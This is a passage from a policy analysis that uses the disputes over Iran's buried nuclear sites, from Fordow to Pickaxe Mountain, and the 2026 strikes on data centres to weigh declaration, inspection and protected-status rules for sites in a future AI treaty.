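Iran's formal breach concerned when it gave notice of its Fordow enrichment plant. Under a rule Iran accepted in 2003, a state must tell the IAEA about a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one. In March 2007, Iran went back to an older rule, which normally required notice only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Under the older rule, Iran had declared Fordow early, since it planned to open the plant in 2011. The IAEA replied that Iran could not drop the newer rule and had broken it even by Iran's own dates. In a November 2009 resolution, reproduced by Informed Comment (2009),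 the agency's board objected that Iran had built the plant despite its duty to suspend enrichment and had failed to give notice.

Inspectors then visited Fordow regularly, but that did not satisfy Israel. In early 2012, around the time Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20% there, Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, warned that the programme was about to enter a "zone of immunity" from Israeli attack. Barak objected to the plant's depth, which inspections could not change.

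The 2015 nuclear deal also set stricter terms for Fordow, the deeper plant. Iran could keep enriching uranium at Natanz within tight limits, but had to stop enriching at Fordow for 15 years and turn it into a research centre. Inspectors had close access to both sites. The deal began to break down when the United States left it in 2018, and Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow the following year.

### Sabotage and the move underground

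In July 2020, a fire destroyed a hall at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges. Rodgers, in *CSIS Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals Possible Signs of Renewed Nuclear Activity*, considers sabotage the likely cause. The head of Iran's nuclear organisation, Ali Akbar Salehi, promised a larger hall "in the heart of the mountain near Natanz", and construction began that year. Iran also moved 174 centrifuges at Natanz from a pilot plant above ground to the underground halls. In November 2020, IAEA head Rafael Grossi confirmed that they were running there, in remarks collected by the Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation. He said that this had not significantly increased output, though it broke the 2015 deal.

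The underground halls did not keep saboteurs out. In April 2021, an explosion cut their power and wrecked centrifuges. Iran blamed Israel and within a week began enriching uranium to 60%. That is far above what power reactors need and much closer to the 90% typical of weapons.

That June, attackers struck a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, that made centrifuge parts. The attack destroyed one of the IAEA's four cameras there and badly damaged another. Iran removed all four, said it was investigating whether the saboteurs had used them, and kept the agency from installing new ones until December. The IAEA denied that its cameras had helped the attackers. Iran later moved the work to Isfahan and to an underground part of Natanz. A government that allows cameras at a site will probably suspect them if the site is attacked, even if they had nothing to do with it.

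Inspectors were losing access before the attack on Karaj. In February 2021, under a law passed after the assassination of a leading Iranian nuclear scientist, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and again stopped giving early notice of new plants. It also withheld camera recordings, hoping to get American sanctions lifted. In September, Grossi said the agency's confidence that it could reconstruct what had happened between visits had "significantly further declined", according to the Crisis Group. Iran removed another 27 cameras in June 2022 after the IAEA's board criticised it. The agency has not seen inside the centrifuge workshops since early 2021.

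### The tunnels near Natanz

The mountain Salehi meant is about a mile south of the Natanz plant, and American analysts call it Pickaxe Mountain. Iranian officials say the tunnels are for making centrifuges (Taddonio, 2025, *Inside the Discovery of New Activity at Pickaxe Mountain*), but some analysts think Iran could enrich uranium there. Rodgers adds that Iran might move its uranium metalworking into the mountain.

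Grossi told reporters in April 2025 that he had asked Iran what the tunnels were for and that Iran had answered, "it's none of your business". He could not rule out that Iran would store undeclared material there, but he declined to guess its intentions. Al-Monitor (2025) also quotes him calling Iran's refusal to give early notice "unique in the world".

Some estimates put the tunnels 80 to 100 metres deep. Bermudez warns that these estimates rely on the size of the heaps of excavated rock, which is much the same whether a tunnel goes down or sideways. Satellites also can't show whether the mountain contains an assembly line or an enrichment plant. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, made this point in September 2025 and called for inspectors to settle the matter, two months after Iran had suspended cooperation with them.

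### The strikes of 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared material and sites. The same day, Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning and the visit never took place. Iran has since argued that the board's finding prepared the way for the attack, according to Ynet.

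The United States struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. Its heaviest bunker-busting bomb can reportedly penetrate 60 metres of ground, which was not enough to reach Fordow directly. American aircraft dropped 12 of these bombs around a ventilation shaft so the blast would travel down it to the centrifuge hall. At Isfahan, cruise missiles hit the tunnel entrances. According to UN News' *Iran-Israel crisis* (2025), Grossi expected the damage to be "very significant", while Iran reported no rise in radiation outside the three sites.

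Burying Fordow made it much harder to destroy, but not immune to attack. Bermudez infers that the attackers knew the site in detail and may have had its blueprints. That gives any government with a bunker a reason to keep the bunker's layout from inspectors, who need at least some of the same information.

By the time of the attack, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). With further enrichment, that could be enough for about ten bombs. The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, told the IAEA's board that such a stock had "no credible civilian justification". Since the attack, nobody outside Iran has verified where the uranium is.

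According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), by late February 2026 inspectors had visited all the declared facilities that were not hit in the strikes, except a reactor in the early stages of construction, but none of those that were. Iran said that continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Grossi answered that cooperation could not wait for the threats to end. On 28 February, two days after US-Iranian talks in Geneva, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

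Iran kept reinforcing its tunnels throughout. The Deccan Chronicle's *Satellite Images Show Iran Fortifying Sites Amid US Tensions* cites a research institute's finding that Iran had backfilled tunnel entrances at Isfahan before the February attack. The institute thought this would protect the tunnels against commandos as well as air strikes. In June, Iran promised the United States that it would leave its nuclear programme unchanged. FDD (2026), a Washington policy group critical of Iran, reported in July that tunnelling and hardening had continued at Pickaxe Mountain. Bermudez later found more construction traffic there in 2026 than in any of the previous six years.

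The dispute remained open in December 2026. In September, the IAEA's board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council. By November, the agency still did not know where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in the previous quarter the agency had inspected only the Bushehr power plant in Iran. Iran's envoy said that holding Iran responsible for the disruption was blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet.

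American forces had not struck Pickaxe Mountain in either campaign (Cook, 2026, *Trump eyes Pickaxe Mountain in fresh Iran threat*). On 26 November, President Trump named it as the first target if strikes resumed. He also acknowledged that the United States had seen no real activity there, according to Hessoun (2026, *Iran : Trump désigne Pickaxe Mountain comme cible*).

### What observers objected to

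The table sorts the main objections that officials and analysts raised in each episode.

| Episode | Burial | Late declaration | Size | Enrichment level | Reduced inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, 2002–2009 | Not a main objection | Yes, exiles exposed it first | Not a main objection | Security Council opposed any enrichment | Yes, from 2006 |
| Fordow, 2009–2015 | Yes, by Israel | Yes, by the IAEA and Western leaders | Yes, too small for reactor fuel | Yes, once it neared 20% | No, inspectors had regular access |
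| Sabotage and relocation, 2020–2022 | Not a main objection | Yes, Iran ended early notice | No | Yes, 60% from April 2021 | Yes, workshops and cameras |
| Strikes of June 2025 | Mainly affected the choice of weapons | Yes, undeclared material and sites | Yes, size of the uranium stock | Yes, 60% | Yes, poor cooperation |
| Isfahan plant, 2025–2026 | Not a main objection | Yes, Iran has not given its location | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, inspectors have never entered |
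| Pickaxe Mountain, 2020–2026 | Yes, by the United States and analysts | Yes, by the IAEA | Yes, by some analysts | No known enrichment | Yes, inspectors have never entered |

The most consistent complaint is late declaration. Iran could have avoided it at Fordow by writing to the IAEA two years earlier. An earlier letter would have revealed the plant's location to Iran's enemies, but it would not have made the plant any easier to bomb, because American, British and French intelligence had found the site anyway.

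### Protected reactors that caused no alarm

Governments accept very strong walls around power reactors. Since 2009, American rules have required designers of new reactors to assess the impact of a large airliner. They must show that the reactor core would stay cooled or the containment building would stay intact, and that the spent fuel would remain safe. West Germany designed its later reactors to survive a Phantom fighter jet crash. Neighbouring governments had good reason to approve, because the concrete protects them too.

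A few reactors were even underground. France's Chooz A power reactor, which it shared with Belgium, ran in a rock cavern from 1967 to 1991. Norway's Halden research reactor was inside a hill, and scientists from many countries worked on its experiments for decades. Neither caused an international crisis, so countries can evidently trust an underground site, at least when foreigners share the work and their governments are on good terms with the owner.

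Iran has its own example in Bushehr, an above-ground nuclear plant that Russia built and supplies with fuel. Inspectors have kept returning there despite the wars. Even so, Iran reported several attacks on the site in March and April 2026, and satellite images showed damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor, which was unharmed.

These cases can't show that inspection explains the difference, because an ordinary power reactor is a poor starting point for a secret bomb, while an enrichment plant can make bomb material directly. A fairer comparison would be a deeply buried enrichment plant that a government had declared on time and opened fully to inspectors while its enemies were considering air strikes. No plant fits that description. Fordow between 2009 and 2015 comes closest, but Iran had declared it late.

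### Was burial damning in itself?

Natanz is the best evidence that building underground was not itself the objection. Iran put its enrichment halls there underground, as at Fordow, yet the 2015 deal let it keep enriching at Natanz under inspection. When the IAEA's board criticised Fordow, it objected to the enrichment and to Iran's failure to give notice, which would have been equally objectionable above ground. Suspicion of the tunnels near Natanz also grew largely because Iran would not say what they were for. On this reading, Iran could have had its bunkers if it had declared them early and given inspectors continued access.

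But Barak objected to Fordow while inspectors were visiting it, and the 2015 deal stopped enrichment there despite the promise of close inspection. The negotiators probably had several reasons, including the plant's secret origins, but its depth made it harder to respond to cheating there with force. Trump's threat against Pickaxe Mountain also suggests that a site's depth is itself a concern, although the threat came after Iran had refused inspectors access for years.

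Each explanation fits some of Iran's critics better than others. The IAEA does not carry out military strikes, so an underground hall was no worse for it than one above ground, provided its inspectors could get in. Israel and the United States wanted to be able to destroy the plants, so the depth was a problem for them even when the inspectors' reports were good. Early notice and full access would probably have reassured most other governments, but would have done less to reassure Israel.

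Iran's explanation in 2009 was that Natanz was in danger of attack. Saboteurs and two air forces have since hit the site, and Stuxnet reached it as well. The fear was justified, but that did not prove the purpose was peaceful, because a government planning a bomb would have had even more reason to expect an attack. Someone judging a bunker therefore has to ask what it protects.

The sabotage also made the problem worse. The 2020 fire led Iran to build the hall inside the mountain, and the attack on Karaj led to the loss of cameras. After the 2025 strikes, Iran kept inspectors out of the sites that mattered most. Iran chose these responses and was also using access to bargain, so the attackers don't bear all the blame. Still, anyone who plans to restrain a rival by sabotage should expect the rival to dig deeper and admit fewer inspectors.

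### What one case can tell AI negotiators

Iran is only one case, and its history is unusual. The IAEA concluded in 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated effort on nuclear weapons before the end of 2003, and the country has been in open conflict with Israel and the United States for decades. Burial, secrecy, high enrichment and restricted inspection often occurred together, so nobody can say how much alarm each would have caused alone. Building openly does not guarantee safety from attack either. Iraq's Osirak reactor was above ground, declared and under inspection when Israel bombed it in 1981.

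Iran's case shows that protecting a nuclear site can be seen as a threat. It also shows that the widely accepted duty to protect such sites from theft does little to justify a government's efforts to protect them from bombing. An AI treaty that permitted isolated networks and strict vetting would therefore not make an underground data centre acceptable, even if its owner honestly feared missiles.

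The dispute over Fordow suggests a rule for that case. A government would have to declare a buried or heavily defended AI site when it decided to build it, under a fixed deadline that it could not drop unilaterally. Rivals would then learn of the site from its owner years before the first chips arrived, and could ask for an inspection while the building was still empty. Pickaxe Mountain shows that an unexplained tunnel can become a target before anyone knows of any work inside.

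The rule should also cover what happens after an attack. The owners of Iran's bombed sites had an obvious reason to refuse visitors, and the inspectors left the country for safety. An AI agreement could set out in advance how soon inspectors return, what the host must report first, and which details of the damage it may withhold. The Cairo agreement of September 2025 was meant to settle such procedures for Iran after the bombing, but Iran cancelled it within three months.

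Inspectors in Iran knew that enrichment to 60% was far more than a power reactor needs, and they knew how much uranium they had lost track of. Inspectors returning to a bombed AI site would have no comparable figures for a model's abilities or for copies of its weights.

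## Whether AI sites can count as peaceful, and what that would protect

The Amended Convention covers only nuclear material and facilities in peaceful use, so its duty to guard doesn't apply to most of the material that could be used in a bomb. NTI has estimated that about 83% of the world's highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium is outside civilian programmes, mainly in warheads, military stockpiles and fuel for naval reactors.

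The exclusion does less damage than that figure suggests, because outsiders usually know which countries have a military programme. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, only five members may have nuclear weapons. The others must put their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, with a narrow exception for uses such as submarine reactors. Iran's secret enrichment plant was alarming partly because Iran had made that promise. A rival learns very little from a closed plutonium vault in Russia or the United States, because everyone knows both countries make warheads.

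No comparable promise exists for AI. Negotiators who wanted to protect only peaceful AI sites would first have to define what counts as peaceful. If a rival then noticed a heavily guarded site outside the treaty, it would have to guess why the owner had left it out.

### One building, many customers

Cloud companies such as Amazon rent out computing power in their data centres. On a single day, one building might process a supermarket's orders, run a university's protein simulations and sort drone footage for an army. Hickey, Glick and colleagues explain in *In the Line of Fire* (2026) that software often keeps military and civilian data apart while both run on the same physical equipment. Unlike plutonium, which can't be in a warhead and fuel a power reactor on the same day, a chip can switch from a civilian job to a military one in seconds.

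AI models are even harder than chips to classify as civilian or military. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, the US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud, while millions of civilians use Claude models for ordinary work. A developer may not know during training which customers will matter most. Even an inspector who could read all the training code might be unable to classify the project as either.

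ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) warns that armed forces make civilian infrastructure a more plausible target when they put their data and models in a shared commercial cloud. Iran's actions in March 2026 were a test of that argument.

### The attacks on data centres in 2026

On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A nearby drone strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Russia had fired a cruise missile at a Ukrainian government data centre in 2022, but UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) describes the Gulf strikes as the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting commercial ones.

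The drones damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the fire-suppression systems then caused water damage. Amazon divides each region into "availability zones", groups of data centres that are supposed to fail independently. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* reproduces a company status notice that lists two of the three UAE zones as significantly impaired. Customers across the Gulf lost access to banking, payment and food-delivery services. Further Iranian attacks damaged Amazon's Bahrain sites in March and April, according to SMEX, a digital rights group.

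*AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in September Amazon gave up on recovering data held only in one of the UAE zones, and that its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or surviving copies.

Iranian state television said the attacks were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. According to Hickey and colleagues, Iran also argued that the US military had used the sites to host systems for intelligence analysis and war simulations. No public evidence confirms or refutes this. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* points out that the Pentagon normally requires cloud contractors to keep its data in the United States or on its own premises. It adds that if any armed forces used the Gulf sites, it was more likely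 to run AI close to the fighting than to store files.

Attacks on data centres spread quickly. American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two in Tehran on 5 March, and an attack damaged an Oracle site in Dubai about a month after the first strikes. Iran then named 18 technology companies as legitimate targets, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. In late September, Russian attacks damaged at least six Ukrainian data centres, which Moscow said were supporting Ukraine's armed forces. In October, Ukraine hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. Two of them housed all three supercomputers Yandex uses to train AI, according to Antoniuk's *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (2026). CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) cites a conservative estimate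 of 27 attacks by 17 October.

### When an army may attack a data centre

The law of armed conflict classes every object as either civilian or military and forbids attacks on civilian ones. A data centre is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. The attacker may consider the enemy's current and planned use of the site.

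Three hypothetical data centres show how this works. The first holds hospital and shop records, so it is civilian. The second runs a program that picks targets for an air force and also serves a bank, so it is a military objective. The third trained a military model last year but now trains only a shopping assistant. According to Just Security, past training is not enough to make a site a target, so the third is civilian unless the attacker has good evidence that military work will resume. A company's contract with an army is not enough either, because the particular building has to contribute to military action.

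On the prevailing view, an attacker that is unsure whether a site is civilian must treat it as civilian. It certainly can't bomb the site to find out what is inside, which is what Iranian television seemed to describe. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) concludes that the Gulf strikes were probably war crimes. Just Security is more cautious, which is reasonable because nobody outside the companies and armed forces involved knows what the targeted servers were doing.

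Lawyers disagree about mixed sites. Suppose the second data centre has 1,000 racks and the air force uses 50. The United States and Israel hold that the whole building is a military objective and that the attacker need not count the other 950 racks as civilian damage. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the attacker must weigh the loss of those racks against the military advantage and consider less destructive methods, such as a cyber operation that disables only the air force's access. Under both views, the attacker must count deaths it can foresee, for instance if a hospital loses its records, but not inconvenience to the bank's customers.

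Whether a site is civilian doesn't show how close it is to automating AI research, which is what a rival most wants to know. A private laboratory with no military customers could be months away and still be a civilian object, while a warehouse that relays drone video would be a target. The law of armed conflict would therefore give supporters of MAIM little help in justifying a strike on the laboratory. It also applies only once fighting starts. Before then, an attacker would need a justification under the United Nations Charter for using force at all.

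### The defender's duty to separate

Governments must also take feasible precautions to protect their own civilians from attacks. Just Security describes three ways to do this with data centres. Armed forces can use their own sites, as South Korea does with its Defense Integrated Data Center. They can rent commercial computing but keep it in physically separate units, such as the portable data centres that Amazon supplies to the Pentagon. If they have to share buildings with civilian users, they can at least avoid those that hold critical civilian data such as health records.

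The word "feasible" weakens the duty. UNIDIR considers it unsettled whether governments must physically separate military computing from civilian computing. Hickey and colleagues think that many companies cannot separate the two at present, especially when an army buys the same product as everyone else. Israel has argued that large commercial providers offer computing it could not get from state-owned sites. Separation is also easier to plan than to add later. Klonowska and Schmitt stress in *Data Centers at War* (2026) that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the risk to civilians in wartime.

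Separation would make the remaining commercial sites easier to call peaceful. It would also create openly military AI sites that their owners would have strong reasons to fortify, and the UAE may soon build some. After the Iranian attacks, it began revising plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus near Abu Dhabi, a joint project with the United States, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026) reports that officials are considering several dispersed sites, some underground, with missile and drone defences, and may put the most sensitive facilities, such as military data centres, inside mountains.

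Few people suspect the UAE of planning an AI breakout. Its government has a defensive reason to protect data centres, because drones have hit data centres on its territory. If other governments also conclude that data centres need protection from attack, a buried data centre will be weaker evidence of a breakout than it was before 2026.

### Does protected status restrain attackers?

Iran attacked Amazon's data centres even though they had the ordinary protection that the laws of war give civilian objects. Nuclear power stations have stronger protection under Article 56 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The article prohibits attacks on them, even when they are military objectives, if an attack may release radiation and cause severe civilian losses. This protection ends only if the station's electricity gives "regular, significant and direct support" to military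 operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support.

AI negotiators could borrow two features of that rule. First, it allows some mixed use, so a power station doesn't lose its special protection merely because an army base draws some electricity from it. Second, it allows defences built solely to protect the station, provided their weapons can only repel attackers. On paper, this makes air defence at a reactor lawful, an assurance the Amended Convention doesn't give.

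The rule has large gaps, however. It covers power stations but not enrichment plants or research reactors. The United States, Israel, Iran, India and Pakistan are not parties to the Protocol, so Article 56 did not bind the governments that fought over Iran's nuclear sites.

Russia and Ukraine are both parties, and the Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine shows how far the rule reaches. Russian troops captured the plant, Europe's largest, in March 2022 after a battle that set fire to a training building, and they have occupied it since. IAEA staff have been there since September 2022 and have reported military vehicles in the turbine halls and mines around the perimeter. Drones struck the site in April 2024, one hitting the dome over a reactor, and each side blamed the other. By the end of 2025, fighting had cut off all outside power at least ten times, leaving diesel generators to run the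 cooling pumps.

All six reactors are shut down, and nobody has reported a major release of radiation. The two armies have apparently avoided causing one, but Article 56 may not be the reason, since wind could carry radiation into either country. The Kakhovka dam had the same legal protection but contained no radioactive material. An explosion destroyed it in June 2023 while Russia controlled it, flooding towns downstream and draining the reservoir that had supplied the plant's cooling water. Ukraine blames Russia, which denies responsibility.

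India and Pakistan chose a simpler rule, under which neither government has to prove that a site is peaceful. In an agreement signed on 31 December 1988, each promised not to attack the other's nuclear installations, including enrichment and reprocessing plants, or help anyone else to do so. Every 1 January since 1992, they have exchanged lists of these sites with their latitude and longitude. The lists are secret, and each side reportedly doubted at first that the other's was complete.

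The exchange continued through the Kargil war of 1999 and was still taking place in January 2026, eight months after the two countries had bombarded each other's air bases. Neither is known to have attacked a listed site. This is the best record of the three, though the agreement is not the only reason for it, since each side also fears nuclear retaliation and fallout. At minimum, it shows that enemies can tell each other where their most sensitive sites are without provoking an attack.

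A wrecked data centre releases no radiation, so an attacker has less selfish reason to spare one than to spare a nuclear plant. The historian Phillips O'Brien expects governments to treat data centres as legitimate strategic targets from now on (OBrien 2026, *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*). Fear of retaliation could still restrain them. President Zelensky described the Yandex strikes as a response "in kind" to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres. The Protocol forbids reprisals against civilian objects, so retaliation would not legally justify attacking one, but his statement suggests that each side might spare the other's sites to keep its own safe. China and the United States could make the same bargain, because both have large, expensive data centres that they could not hide. Such a bargain would be least reliable at a laboratory near a breakout, which a rival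 might attack even if it expected to lose its own data centres.

### Drawing the line by site

An AI treaty that copied the nuclear exclusion would leave out every data centre that did any work for armed forces. Many of the world's largest sites might lose their peaceful status because of one customer, the Pentagon, whose main cloud contract covers Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

Article 56 offers a better test, under which a site could count as peaceful unless it gave regular, significant and direct support to military operations. Processing an army's payroll would not disqualify a data centre, but running a program that chose targets every day would. Governments would still argue over borderline cases, and a government that wanted to avoid inspection could give a laboratory enough military work to disqualify it.

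The strictness of the test determines what a rival learns when a government leaves a site out of those it counts as peaceful. Suppose the rival at first sees a 10% chance that the government is planning a breakout, then finds a heavily protected site that has been left out. The percentages in this example are invented.

| Rule | Governments planning a breakout that would leave the site out | Other governments that would leave it out | Rival's new estimate |
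|---|---|---|---|
| Any military work disqualifies a site | 95% | 80% | About 12% |
| Only regular, significant and direct support disqualifies it | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| Every large site must be on a peaceful or a military list | 50% | 5% | About 53% |

Under the first rule, the omission is almost worthless as a warning because nearly every government has an innocent reason for it.

### Drawing the line by workload

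Governments could instead classify each job that runs on the chips. A site would then count as peaceful while it ran civilian jobs. For foreign sites, Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) suggests that governments decide which workloads may run in which countries. Hickey and colleagues recommend that companies consider labelling military jobs or sending them through separate equipment.

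This fits the way data centres operate, but a drone can't single out one workload. The labels would be more useful against cyber operations, where an attacker can sometimes choose which systems to disable. The ICRC is developing a "digital emblem", a cryptographic counterpart to the red cross, that hospitals and some humanitarian organisations could use to identify their systems to hackers. The emblem suits them because their status is clear. A training run for a general-purpose model has no clear status, because both a hospital and an army may use the finished model.

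Sorting by workload also lets an owner hide computing by labelling it military. Suppose the owner in the earlier inspection example labelled 30% of the site's 36 million monthly chip-hours military and closed those records to inspectors. That would leave 10.8 million chip-hours unexplained each month, enough to finish the example's 30-million-chip-hour training run in under three months instead of more than eight. A rival would have no undeclared site to ask about, because the secret computing would take place inside a site that was officially peaceful.

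### Drawing the line by declared list

The India-Pakistan agreement avoids definitions because each government names the sites it wants the other to spare. An AI version could work without deciding whether a cloud company's military customers disqualify its sites. But if governments could list sites without accepting any conditions, one planning a breakout would list its laboratory first, and the agreement would protect the project its rival feared.

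Listing a site as off-limits to attack should therefore come with conditions. The site's owner could agree to inspection and to limits on military work there in return for a promise that nobody would attack it. A government that refused inspection could leave the site off the list, and its rival would not know whether the government was protecting a breakout or ordinary military secrets.

A second list would reduce that ambiguity. Each government would declare the location of every large AI site and mark it as peaceful or military. Military sites would not be inspected, but would get no promise of safety beyond ordinary law. Armies would dislike giving their enemies the coordinates, though the coordinates of the largest sites would reveal little. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* notes that such data centres use hundreds of megawatts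 at fixed, known addresses. A heavily protected site on neither list would be a serious warning, because an ordinary government would have little reason to omit it.

The table assumes that half the governments planning a breakout would put the project on a list, and the military list would be the obvious choice. Negotiators would have to limit how many chips each government could keep at military sites, and a limit low enough to prevent a breakout might be lower than any major army would accept.
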